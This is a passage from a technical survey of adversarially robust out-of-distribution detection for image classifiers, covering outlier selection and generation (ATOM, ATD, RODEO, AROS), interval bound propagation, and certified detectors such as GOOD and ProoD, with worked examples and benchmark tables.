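The drawback is the exponential term in the bound on n′. In the same example γ⁴ is about 55, so even with C = 1 the bound requires about 10²⁴ outliers. If the informative outliers cover the sphere perfectly evenly, the learner can average them, and the requirement drops to about d/(ν²γ²), or roughly four million for ν = 1%. Real outlier collections are unlikely to surround the data so evenly.

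The first condition also limits the attack budget. With σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 and C = 1, the example allows a budget of about 0.15 brightness levels, while the experiments used 8. A larger γ would allow a larger budget but make the exponential far worse.

Proposition 1 explains how discarding both the hardest and the easiest outliers can help, but its guarantee doesn't extend to a trained ATOM network. It assumes a ball-shaped detector, a single round of selection, and attacks on OOD inputs only, whereas ATOM trains a neural network and selects outliers again on each pass. Chen and colleagues say the analysis extends to mixtures of Gaussians.

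### Why distance from the data might matter

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, use a one-dimensional example to argue for near outliers. Suppose that in-distribution values run from 0 to 0.40, OOD values run from 0.46 to 0.96, and an attacker can move any value by up to 0.03. The attacker can then raise an in-distribution value to 0.43 or lower an OOD value to 0.43, so 0.43 is the only threshold that withstands both attacks.

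If the training outliers start at 0.60, attack training can separate them from the in-distribution values with any threshold between 0.43 and 0.57, and the training data don't determine which one the detector learns. With a threshold of 0.50, the detector accepts OOD values up to 0.53 under attack, which is 14% of them if they are evenly spread. With 0.57, it accepts 28%. If the outliers start at 0.46 instead, only 0.43 works. In general, if the ideal threshold is a and the outliers start at a + r, the acceptable thresholds run from a to a + r − ε, and this range shrinks to a single point as r falls to ε.

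The conclusion depends on a gap of exactly 2ε between in-distribution and OOD values. If the OOD values started at 0.56, every threshold from 0.43 to 0.53 would withstand both attacks, and more distant outliers would do less harm or none.

Researchers usually set the detector's threshold after training, using in-distribution scores. In the example on a line, someone who knows the budget can place the threshold at 0.43 without any outliers, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Distant outliers do harm when they distort the order of the scores, which this example can't show.

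The example also assumes that no outlier is closer to the in-distribution data than the real OOD inputs are. An outlier at 0.38 would move the threshold into that data, a problem that ATOM's q addresses.

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, study a case with more than one direction. In-distribution inputs form a Gaussian cluster around zero, OOD inputs form one around a point a, and training outliers form one around a′, all with a standard deviation of 1. The best robust boundary between the in-distribution data and the outliers is a flat surface halfway to a′. Under attacks of length ε, the detector then accepts a share

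1 − Φ(‖a‖·cos θ − ‖a′‖/2 − ε)

of the OOD inputs, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and θ is the angle between a and a′.

When the OOD inputs are at a distance of 4 in the same direction as the outliers, and ε = 0.5, the detector accepts 6.7% of attacked OOD inputs if the outliers are at a distance of 4, 30.9% if they are at 6 and 69.1% if they are at 8. Outliers can also be too close. Moving them from 4 to 3 lowers the share of attacked OOD inputs that the detector accepts to 2.3%, but raises the share of attacked in-distribution inputs that it rejects from 6.7% to 15.9%.

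The direction of the outliers matters as much as their distance. When they are at the ideal distance of 4 but at an angle of 60 degrees to the OOD inputs, the detector again accepts 69.1% of those inputs. Mirzaei and colleagues also consider the worst direction, with clusters so tight that their width hardly matters. If all the outliers lie on one side of the data, the OOD inputs can lie on the opposite side, where the detector accepts them all. If the outliers surround the data on a sphere, the best boundary is a smaller sphere and the error is zero. However, their proof uses infinitely many outlier clusters, and surrounding data in thousands of dimensions with a finite collection is much harder.

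In *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, Zhu, Geng and colleagues (2023) also argue that earlier methods wrongly assume the collected outliers cover the whole boundary between in-distribution and OOD data. Their method alters existing outliers over several optimisation steps during training, so that the network also trains on examples beyond the original collection.

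### Generating features with ATD

Selection can only find outliers that are already in the pool. ATD, from Azizmalayeri and colleagues, adds a generator G that learns to produce outliers the detector currently accepts as in-distribution. G and a discriminator D train against each other, as in a GAN, and D also serves as the detector.

Attacking the in-distribution images makes D's task harder. A generator of whole images could then fool D easily and would have little reason to cover a broad range of outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore generate features, the much shorter lists of numbers inside a network. They take a classifier that someone has already trained to resist label attacks and remove its last layer, leaving a feature extractor f. The discriminator maximises

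E[log min over δ of D(f(x + δ))] + α·E[log(1 − max over δ′ of D(f(x′ + δ′)))] + (1 − α)·E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where D gives the probability that its input is in-distribution, x is an in-distribution image, x′ is a real outlier and z is random noise. The generator tries to make the last term small by producing features that D accepts. The weight α divides the outlier loss between real and generated examples.

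ATD perturbs the images but not the generated features, because the generator already aims to fool the discriminator D. In a test by Azizmalayeri and colleagues with points in a plane, attacking only the generated points did not make the detector robust on OOD points. They suggest this may be because the generated points keep changing, so the detector has no fixed points to fit its boundary to.

In a later comparison, Mirzaei and colleagues attacked both in-distribution and OOD inputs with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Averaged over nine OOD test sets, ATD's AUROC fell from 94.3% to 69.1% under attack on CIFAR-10, and from 87.7% to 54.8% on CIFAR-100. ATD still needs a collection of real outliers to stabilise its training.

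### Turning in-distribution images into outliers with RODEO

RODEO, by Mirzaei and colleagues, generates whole images and uses text to determine what they show. It uses CLIP, the vision-language model described earlier, and a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step.

1. Look up words close in meaning to each in-distribution label, such as "nail" for "screw", and discard any that are too similar. Add labels for damaged versions, such as "broken screw".
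2. Take an in-distribution image and add noise to it, between 30% and 60% of the way to pure noise.
3. Remove the noise with the diffusion model, while CLIP steers each step towards one of the new labels.
4. Discard the result if CLIP finds that it still matches the original label too well. The cut-off is the average match between ImageNet images and wrong labels.
5. Train a classifier with an extra class for the generated images, attacking these and the in-distribution images alike.

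Starting from a real image keeps the outlier close to it in style, and varying the noise produces both slight and drastic changes. The last filter deals with contamination, as q does in ATOM, but it selects images by content instead of rank.

In the nine-dataset comparison, RODEO's AUROC under attack was 69.5% on CIFAR-10 and 64.7% on CIFAR-100. It outperformed ATD negligibly on CIFAR-10 and by about ten points on CIFAR-100.

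A more direct test kept RODEO's training and changed only the outliers. The detector learned one class or kind of image at a time and had to reject the others. These are the AUROCs under attack:

| In-distribution data | Gaussian noise | ImageNet photographs | Dream-OOD | RODEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.2% | 69.3% | 24.7% | 70.2% |
| MNIST digits | 11.6% | 42.8% | 51.4% | 94.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 15.0% | 82.0% | 45.9% | 87.2% |
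| Head CT scans | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 68.6% |
| Covid-19 images | 0.0% | 23.4% | 0.1% | 58.3% |
| Industrial products | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.7% | 14.9% |

For CIFAR-10, ordinary ImageNet photographs are nearly as good as RODEO's generated outliers, so the generator is hardly worth using. The generator matters for digits and medical scans, which look nothing like web photographs. Dream-OOD learns a representation of the in-distribution data and generates images from its low-probability regions, but these images often differ in style from the in-distribution data.

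On some of these datasets, the results may overstate how well RODEO detects OOD inputs in general. When "cat" is the only in-distribution class of CIFAR-10, dogs are among the OOD inputs, and "dog" is an obvious neighbour of "cat". A generator that draws on word meanings can thus produce examples of the classes in the test. Someone building a detector for OOD inputs of this kind could benefit in the same way, but the results are weaker evidence of how RODEO performs on inputs that no nearby word describes.

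### Synthetic features and stable dynamics in AROS

AROS, from Mirzaei and Mathis, creates outliers in feature space, so it needs no outlier images, generator network or text. It first trains a classifier on attacked in-distribution images and removes the last layer. It then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, samples points from it, and keeps only those in regions of low probability. Finally, it trains a second stage to separate these outliers from real in-distribution features.

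Part of the second stage is a neural ordinary differential equation, a network h that specifies how a list of features z should move over time:

dz/dt = h(z)

The features start at the classifier's output and move for five units of time before a final layer uses them to make a decision. An equilibrium is a point where h(z) = 0, so z does not change. Mirzaei and Mathis want stable equilibria, meaning that features that start nearby move back towards them. If a perturbed image's features start near those of the original, they should then finish close to the same point and receive the same decision.

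Near an equilibrium, a small displacement v changes approximately as dv/dt = A·v, where A is the matrix of derivatives of h. The displacement shrinks toward zero if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. With a single eigenvalue of −1, for example, a displacement shrinks to e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of its original size after five units of time.

Computing eigenvalues throughout training would take a lot of computation, so AROS uses a simpler sufficient condition. If every diagonal entry of A is negative and larger in absolute value than the other entries in its row combined, all the eigenvalues have negative real parts. The training loss adds penalties for breaking this condition and for starting far from an equilibrium. (The diagonal penalty is printed with a sign that would push the entries upwards, presumably a misprint, since the paper's text describes the opposite.) The final layer has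 orthogonal weights, which should keep the equilibria for in-distribution and OOD inputs apart.

Mirzaei and Mathis tested AROS with 1,000 PGD steps and ten random starts, attacking both in-distribution and OOD inputs with a budget of 8/255. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, they report these AUROCs under attack:

| OOD inputs | ATD | RODEO | AROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 37.1% | 37.8% | 80.1% |
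| House numbers (SVHN) | 39.0% | 38.2% | 86.4% |
| Places365 scenes | 59.8% | 70.2% | 83.5% |
| LSUN scenes | 68.1% | 85.1% | 82.4% |
| iSUN scenes | 65.9% | 78.7% | 81.2% |

RODEO targets near outliers, but its worst result was on the near-OOD CIFAR-100 photographs, and its average over nine datasets hid this weakness. ATOM, which leaves in-distribution images unprotected, scored 1.6% on the same photographs under this two-sided attack. Even for AROS, the FPR at 95% TPR on these photographs was 45.2% under attack and 39.3% without an attack.

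The choice of outliers accounts for little of AROS's robustness. Mirzaei and Mathis replaced one component at a time, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD inputs:

| Version | AUROC, unperturbed | AUROC, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.2% | 80.1% |
| Food photographs added as outliers | 90.4% | 81.6% |
| Gaussian noise as outlier features | 85.3% | 76.5% |
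| Uniform noise as outlier features | 81.2% | 74.3% |
| Ordinary final layer | 85.6% | 67.3% |
| Feature extractor trained without attacks | 90.1% | 56.7% |
| No stability penalties | 81.4% | 17.6% |

Using unconditioned Gaussian noise lowers performance under attack by only 3.6 percentage points, while removing the stability penalties lowers it by 62.5. The paper that argues for near outliers on a line therefore gives only weak evidence that they matter much in its own detector.

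Outliers that were too near the in-distribution data reduced robustness far more. The setting β controls how improbable a sampled point must be. At β = 0.1, it must be less probable than 90% of the in-distribution training features, and the AUROC under attack was still 79.5%. At β = 0.25, the AUROC fell to 67.5%. At β = 0.5, many of the supposed outliers look like ordinary in-distribution features, which is the same contamination problem that occurs in image pools, and the AUROC fell to 53.0%.

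The stability penalties encourage stable behaviour around the training features but don't guarantee it for new inputs. They also don't limit how far a small change in the pixels can move the features before the differential equation acts on them. Dynamics that shrink a perturbation also shrink the gradient that PGD follows, so part of the measured robustness could come from making adversarial inputs harder for PGD to find. AutoAttack, which includes a component that needs no gradients, lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 only to 78.9%, and an adaptive version lowered it to 76.4%. These results make a purely numerical failure of PGD less likely, but neither attack was built specifically for a detector that contains a differential equation.

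## Proving that no small perturbation will be accepted

AROS withstood AutoAttack, but a stronger attack might still break it. A certificate can rule this out for a given image. It is a proven upper bound on the classifier's confidence anywhere within the perturbation budget around that image. If the bound is below the detector's threshold, the detector rejects every perturbed version of the image within that budget.

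### What a certificate adds to a failed attack

An attack can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using a small digit classifier and an image of an eight. They ran PGD for 200 steps from 10 random starting points with a perturbation budget of 0.1, and the classifier still labeled the image an eight. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same budget that changed the label to a two.

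Detectors trained on outliers are especially hard to attack reliably. Training rewards equal class probabilities around outliers, and a ReLU network can produce them by switching off every unit in some layer. Its output is then constant and its gradient is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that on MNIST, a random starting change of up to 0.3 often moved the image straight into such a flat region. They found stronger attacks by also starting from higher-contrast versions of the image and from perturbations that had worked on other networks. Without these starting points, some detectors would have seemed far more robust than they were.

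The true worst-case AUROC lies between the guaranteed AUROC and the AUROC measured under attack. The measured value can only be too high, because a better attack might lower it. The guaranteed AUROC uses the certified upper bound as each OOD image's score, so no attack within the budget can produce a lower AUROC. A guaranteed AUROC of zero usually means that the upper bound is close to 100% for every image and therefore proves nothing, not that an attack succeeds.

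### Low confidence far from the data

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, gave the first certificates of low confidence around OOD inputs. Their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), adds two density models to the classifier. One estimates how likely an input x is under the in-distribution, and the other how likely it is among the outliers. With equal weight on both, the confidence is

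(c·p_in(x) + p_out(x)/K) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

where c is the network's own confidence and K is the number of classes. Where p_out is much larger than p_in, the result is close to 1/K, however confident the network is.

Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. If the outlier Gaussians are all wider than the in-distribution ones, p_in falls faster than p_out with distance from the data, and the confidence approaches 1/K. In a one-dimensional example with ten classes, p_in is a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and p_out is a single Gaussian with the same centre and a standard deviation of 2. Even with c = 100%, the confidence is at most 70% at the centre, 38% at a distance of 2 and 10.4% at a distance of 4.

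Meinke and Hein cover a whole neighbourhood by taking the largest value p_in could have there and the smallest value p_out could have. For all points within 1 of the point at distance 4, this gives a bound of 40%. The bound is higher than the true maximum of 16% because the two extreme values occur at opposite ends of the neighbourhood.

The guarantee works for noise, but not for photographs that resemble the training data. A mixture of Gaussians is too crude a model of photographs to separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. CCU also measures distance in a way that depends on the data, so its neighbourhoods are ellipsoids. An ellipsoid large enough to contain every change allowed by a pixel budget is enormous in 3,072 dimensions. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used such ellipsoids to convert CCU's certificates to a pixel budget, even the confidence bounds for uniform noise exceeded the highest confidence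 on any in-distribution test image.

### Interval bound propagation by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) works directly with pixel budgets. It tracks a lower and an upper limit for every unit in the network, starting with x − ε and x + ε for the pixels. For a linear layer with weights W and constants b, the new limits are

upper = W₊·(previous upper) + W₋·(previous lower) + b

lower = W₊·(previous lower) + W₋·(previous upper) + b

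where W₊ keeps only the positive weights and W₋ only the negative ones. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so applying it to both limits gives the limits of its output.

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

g = 1 − h₁ − 2h₂

A higher g means that the input looks more familiar. At x = (0.5, 0.2), h₁ is 0.3, h₂ is 0.2 and g is 0.3. With a budget of 0.1, IBP finds the highest possible g as follows:

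1. The inputs satisfy 0.4 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.6 and 0.1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.3.
2. The smallest x₁ − x₂ is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the largest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so h₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.5.
3. The smallest x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is 0 and the largest is 0.4, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.4.
4. Both hidden units have negative weights in g, so the upper limit uses their lowest values: 1 − 0.1 − 2·0 = 0.9.

No perturbation within the budget can therefore raise g above 0.9. The true maximum is lower. Both units stay on throughout the allowed region, so g there is 2 − 3x₁ − x₂, which is largest at (0.4, 0.1), where it equals 0.7. IBP gives a higher bound because it treats the units as if they could reach their limits independently, much as CCU does with its two densities, but h₁ can be 0.1 only when x₂ is 0.3, and h₂ can be 0 only when x₂ is 0.1.

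Some methods get tighter bounds than IBP by tracking how each unit depends on the inputs. One of them, CROWN, replaces each ReLU with linear bounds. In this example it would give 0.7, because neither ReLU's input is ever negative. *TorchLean* (2026), a system for checking statements about neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, supports both IBP and CROWN.

IBP bounds get looser with depth. Suppose that every unit adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and that all the units stay active. If each input can change by up to r, IBP bounds the change in the unit's output by 10r. After five such layers, an input perturbation of up to 0.01 gives a range of plus or minus 1,000, which is too wide to give a useful bound on the confidence.

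Gowal and colleagues showed that training can solve much of this problem. IBP takes only about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, so they could include its bound in the training loss. Training made the simple bound fairly tight, and the resulting networks beat those trained with more elaborate bounds.

### Training on the certified bound

Bitterwolf and colleagues applied this idea to outliers in a method called GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection). GOOD lowers an upper bound on the confidence at every perturbation, whereas adversarial training lowers the confidence at the worst perturbation PGD can find.

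The confidence depends on differences between logits, so GOOD uses IBP to compute, for every pair of classes, an upper bound D(k, l) on how far the logit of class k can exceed that of class l. It bounds each difference directly, which can give a tighter bound than subtracting separate limits for the two logits. For example, if one logit is 2h and the other is h, with h between 0.1 and 0.5, separate limits allow a difference of 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, but the actual difference is h, which is at most 0.5.

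The certified confidence is then the largest value, over all classes k, of

1 / (exp(−D(k, 1)) + … + exp(−D(k, K)))

With ten classes, if no class's logit can exceed another's by more than 1, the confidence is at most 23%. If the difference can reach 5, the bound is 94%.

For training, GOOD uses only the largest of these leads, D. Its loss is

E[−log p_y(x)] + κ·E[log(D(x′)²/2 + 1)]

where x is an in-distribution image, x′ is an outlier and κ is a weight. Early in training, D can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss. The logarithm keeps it from overwhelming the first term, since even a lead of 1,000 adds only 13.1. For small leads, the outlier loss is close to D²/2 and still pushes them towards zero.

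Training is still fragile. Applying the full outlier loss at once makes the network give every class equal probability on all inputs, including in-distribution images, and it never recovers. On CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues started from a network already trained on outliers and increased the perturbation budget to 0.01 over about 200 of the 900 passes through the data.

Because the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, some show CIFAR-10 classes. The quantile version of GOOD therefore ranks the outliers in each batch by certified loss and applies this loss only to the easiest fraction q. It uses the same loss with a budget of zero for the rest. GOOD₈₀, with q = 0.8, applies the certified loss to 102 of the 128 outliers in each batch and the zero-budget loss to the other 26. ATOM instead discards its hardest candidates.

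### The guarantee on near-OOD photographs

These are the AUROCs for CIFAR-10 classifiers shown CIFAR-100 photographs, with a budget of 0.01 for the attacks and certificates:

| Training | Unperturbed | Under outlier attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GOOD₈₀ | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

GOOD₈₀ is provably better than OE under attack, because its guarantee of 42.3% exceeds the 11.0% that OE achieved against an actual attack. But 42.3% is worse than chance. On average, GOOD₈₀ gave a confidence of 64.1% to CIFAR-10 photographs and 23.1% to unperturbed CIFAR-100 photographs. The average certified bound for the CIFAR-100 photographs was 64.4%, so the proof usually can't rule out that an attacked CIFAR-100 photograph would receive as much confidence as a CIFAR-10 photograph.

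GOOD₁₀₀ has a guaranteed AUROC slightly above chance, but it is much worse at detecting unperturbed photographs than an ordinary classifier trained without outliers, which has an AUROC of 84.3%. A system that receives mostly unperturbed inputs would work better without GOOD₁₀₀.

A better verification method could raise the guarantee for GOOD₁₀₀ by at most half a percentage point, because the true worst case lies between the guaranteed 54.2% and the 54.7% measured under attack. The network itself separates the two datasets poorly under attack. For GOOD₈₀ the range is wider, but even its upper end is below chance.

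ACET is harder to judge because its 74.5% under attack, though well above both GOOD results, might fall under a better attack. Meinke and colleagues report that a stronger verification technique later produced some guarantees for ACET networks, though much weaker ones than GOOD's. ACET also depended more on the budget it was trained for. When Bitterwolf and colleagues tripled the budget to 0.03, ACET's AUROC under attack fell to 34.5%, while GOOD₁₀₀ still guaranteed 46.5%.

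Individual certificates can be much better than the average. For one picture of a chimpanzee, GOOD₈₀ guarantees a confidence below 22.7% for every change within the budget. The guaranteed AUROC is also much higher for uniform noise, at 95.3%. But noise is easy to reject, and near-OOD photographs are among the inputs most likely to matter in practice.

### House numbers and letters

GOOD₁₀₀'s guarantees were far stronger on simpler classification tasks:

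| Trained on (budget) | OOD inputs | Unperturbed | Under outlier attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (0.03) | CIFAR-100 | 99.6% | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| SVHN (0.03) | Smooth noise | 96.7% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| MNIST (0.3) | Fashion-MNIST clothing | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| MNIST (0.3) | EMNIST letters | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |

The house-number classifier's guaranteed AUROC under attack is nearly the same as its AUROC without an attack. Its classification accuracy is 96.3%, slightly higher than the ordinary classifier's 95.5%. Doubling the budget to 0.06 lowers the guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs to 80.6%, while an attack with this budget lowers OE's AUROC to 14.4%. Smooth noise is harder for the detector than photographs, possibly because images of house numbers also consist mostly of smooth areas.

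Good performance on unperturbed inputs implies little about the guarantee, as the results on letters show. GOOD₁₀₀ was not trained on letters, yet its average confidence on them was only 27.1%, compared with 87.9% for OE. Most of the letters that received high confidence looked like digits. But the average certified bound for the letters was 99.2%, slightly higher than the network's average confidence on digits, 98.4%.

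Unlike the CIFAR-10 result, this one leaves the true worst case very uncertain, anywhere from 3.3% to 53.8%. IBP's bounds may be loose around letters, or the attack may have missed perturbations because the gradients were zero. A budget of 0.3 may also be enough to turn some letters into actual digits, as the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues suggest.

### Leaving the classifier out of the proof

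GOOD has to certify the whole classifier, which limits it to fairly shallow networks and requires K² bounds on logit differences for K classes, or 100 bounds for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100. Meinke and colleagues could not train a GOOD classifier to even 25% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

Their own method, ProoD, certifies only a small separate network, the discriminator. It computes a score g(x) and turns it into a probability that the input is in-distribution:

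p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x)))

A separate classifier, which can have any architecture, outputs class probabilities p(y | x, in). ProoD combines the two as

p(y | x) = p(x)·p(y | x, in) + (1 − p(x))/K

In an OE network, a formula of this kind describes the confidence after perfect training. ProoD builds it into the architecture, so it holds exactly. The bound then takes two steps. The classifier's probability can never exceed 1, whatever an attacker does to it, so

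p(y | x) ≤ p(x) + (1 − p(x))/K = ((K − 1)/K)·p(x) + 1/K

This expression grows with p(x). If IBP proves that the discriminator's probability never exceeds p within the budget, the confidence never exceeds

((K − 1)/K)·p + 1/K

For the small network above, IBP gave g ≤ 0.9, so the probability of being in-distribution is at most 1/(1 + exp(−0.9)) ≈ 0.711. With ten classes, the confidence is at most 0.9 × 0.711 + 0.1, about 0.74. Using the true maximum of g, 0.7, would lower the bound on confidence to 0.70, so the looseness of IBP raises the bound by four percentage points.

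The discriminator minimises

E[log(1 + exp(−g(x)))] + E[log(1 + exp(ḡ(x′)))]

where ḡ(x′) is IBP's upper bound on g around an outlier x′. If (0.5, 0.2) were an outlier, its loss would be 1.24, compared with 0.85 if training considered only the unperturbed point. The in-distribution term has no bound, because ProoD doesn't protect in-distribution images.

With the discriminator fixed, Meinke and colleagues train the classifier by applying the OE loss to the combined probabilities. On an unperturbed OOD image, the classifier is usually uncertain, as in ordinary OE. If an attacker makes the classifier confident, the certified limit on the discriminator still caps the combined confidence.

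### Keeping confidence low far from the data

ProoD also addresses the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks far from the origin. It requires all the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. The hidden units feeding that layer are ReLUs, whose outputs are never negative, so any unit whose output keeps growing along a ray lowers g without limit. The probability of being in-distribution then approaches zero and the confidence approaches 1/K.

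The small network meets this requirement, with output weights of −1 and −2. Scaling the input (0.5, 0.2) by a factor β of at least 1 gives g = 2 − 1.7β. At β = 10, g is −15 and the probability of being in-distribution is about 3 in 10 million.

The theorem applies only if at least one of these hidden units grows along the ray. If x₁ is negative and x₂ is zero, both units in the small network stay off and g remains at 1, however far the input moves. Meinke and colleagues used gradient steps to search for such directions in a trained discriminator. In all 100 directions they found, the probability eventually fell to zero.

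### What ProoD guarantees

Training treats in-distribution images and worst-case outliers as equally common, which makes the discriminator too cautious for most uses. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant Δ to g before training the classifier. Setting Δ to 3 amounts to assuming that in-distribution inputs are about 20 times as common as OOD inputs. In the small example, this raises the certified confidence from 74% to 98%. A certified confidence of 98% can still be useful for the AUROC, which depends only on whether in-distribution images score even higher, but not for someone who wants to reject everything below 70%.

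They chose the shift using the kind of outliers seen in training, looking for the best guarantee that didn't make ordinary detection worse than OE. The outliers were from OpenImages for the CIFAR classifiers, and from other ImageNet classes for a classifier of nine types of animal. These are the AUROCs with a budget of 0.01:

| Trained on | OOD inputs | OE, unperturbed | ProoD, unperturbed | ProoD, under attack | ProoD, guaranteed |
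|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.1% | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 97.3% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.4% | 76.6% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| ImageNet animals | Flowers | 96.9% | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| ImageNet animals | Cars | 99.9% | 99.9% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

OE had an AUROC of at most 1.8% under attack in all five cases. ProoD's classification accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of OE's on all three tasks. On CIFAR-10, ProoD's accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 87.4% for a GOOD₈₀ network that Meinke and colleagues trained on the same outliers. The GOOD₈₀ network's guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs was similar to ProoD's, at 47.1%, but its AUROC on unperturbed ones was only 76.7%. ProoD is a better choice than GOOD₈₀ for a system that mostly receives ordinary inputs.

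However, its guarantee on near-OOD photographs is below chance for CIFAR-10 and far below chance for CIFAR-100, and the attacks show that loose bounds are not the cause. The discriminator alone guarantees an AUROC of 57.1% for the CIFAR-10 classifier, but it reaches only 62.9% on unperturbed CIFAR-100 photographs, so the small certified network is not very good at telling the two datasets apart. Meinke and colleagues tried ten architectures and found no relation between the network's size and its guarantee.

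The results are even worse at the standard threshold of 95% TPR, where none of the combined detectors offers a useful guarantee on FPR. ProoD's guaranteed FPR on CIFAR-100 photographs was 99.9%, and an attack reached 99.7%. If the attacked photographs all had about the same score, an AUROC of 46% would mean that a threshold high enough to reject them also rejects about 54% of real CIFAR-10 photographs, when this measure allows only 5%. GOOD₈₀ had a lower FPR under attack, 84.8% on CIFAR-100 photographs and 48.8% on house numbers, but its guaranteed FPR was 100% for both.

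The guarantee remains fairly strong under a larger perturbation budget. At 8/255, about three times the training budget, it fell from 46.1% to 39.2% for CIFAR-100 photographs. In the same tests, Meinke and colleagues found ATOM and ACET far less robust than they had appeared under earlier attacks.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) argues that IBP scales poorly to larger models and that ProoD relies on external outliers. It derives its certificates from random noise instead. ProoD partly avoids the scaling problem by certifying only the small discriminator, but it does need suitable outliers.

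ProoD can also be added to a system already in use. Meinke and colleagues combined the discriminator with a trained OE classifier without retraining the classifier. Detection of unperturbed inputs hardly changed, and the guarantee on CIFAR-100 photographs was 44.7%, slightly lower than with the classifier trained for the purpose.

A certificate covers only the neighbourhood of the image it was computed for. Karunanayake and colleagues expect this limitation to matter even more for OOD detection than for classification. The guaranteed AUROC is proved for one set of test images. For new images from the same source it is a statistical estimate, and for a new kind of OOD input it may be far off, as the difference between its values for noise and for CIFAR-100 photographs shows.

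### Other certificates from 2025 and 2026

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews another way to compute certificates, using networks whose layers have a known Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a constant L for the whole network. A budget of ε can then raise g by at most L·ε, so a single pass through the network is enough for a certificate. In the small example, the two layers have constants of 2 and 3 if we measure a perturbation by its largest change to any input. This gives L = 6 and a bound of 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, the same as IBP. The whole network's true constant is 4, which would give the exact answer of 0.7.

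*Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) uses such a constant in a certified anomaly detector. The bound held for every test point outside the regions the detector had learned, but average AUROC fell from 90.8% to 85.1%, so the uncertified version remains the default. For time series, *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) certifies a smoothed anomaly score against changes that can include shifts in timing.

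Other recent guarantees differ from those of GOOD and ProoD. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) uses extreme value statistics and the distance, inside the network, between an input and its nearest training example. It guarantees that the detector catches adversarial examples only if the perturbation is larger than some minimum, so it doesn't cover very small changes. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep learning from the inputs they receive. Its method limits the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly rejects, but not how many OOD inputs it accepts. The share wrongly rejected averaged about 6% in tests with a target of 10%.

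*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) deals with attacks on the class label. Let q be an input's margin, which measures how far the winning class leads the others. If a perturbation δ changes the label of x, the margin of the altered input x̂ satisfies

q(x̂) ≤ c·L·‖δ‖ − q(x)

where c is a constant and ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation. An altered input can't have crossed the class boundary by much, so one with a margin above c·L·ε cannot be a label attack within the budget ε. But an ordinary photograph of a mailbox may have a large margin without any attack, so this test doesn't replace an OOD detector.

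Certificates for in-distribution images have improved since the 71.2% result for CIFAR-10 that Bitterwolf and colleagues cited in 2020. With a budget of 2/255, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.2% on unperturbed images and a certified accuracy of 65.1%. The 79.2% is still well below ProoD's 95.0%. The certificate also doesn't solve the problem of inlier attacks, because it only guarantees that the correct class stays ahead of the others. With ten classes, the correct class can be ahead with a confidence barely above 10%, and a detector would reject the image.

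## Smoothing the score of an already trained model

GOOD and ProoD need outliers and a network trained for certification. Someone who has only a trained classifier can still change how the detector computes its score. The detector can score many noisy copies of an input and combine the results, or it can move the input slightly along a gradient before scoring it.

### What the median of noisy scores guarantees

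*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) describes smoothing as replacing a model's output at an input with its average output over random nearby inputs, which evens out sharp local changes. For a detector, this means making many copies of an image, adding random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and averaging the copies' scores. An attacker then has to raise the scores of many copies at once.

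Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, took the median of the noisy scores instead of the average. They proved that a perturbation with an L2 norm below r can move the median no further than two percentiles of the noisy scores around the unaltered image:

lower percentile = Φ(−r/σ)

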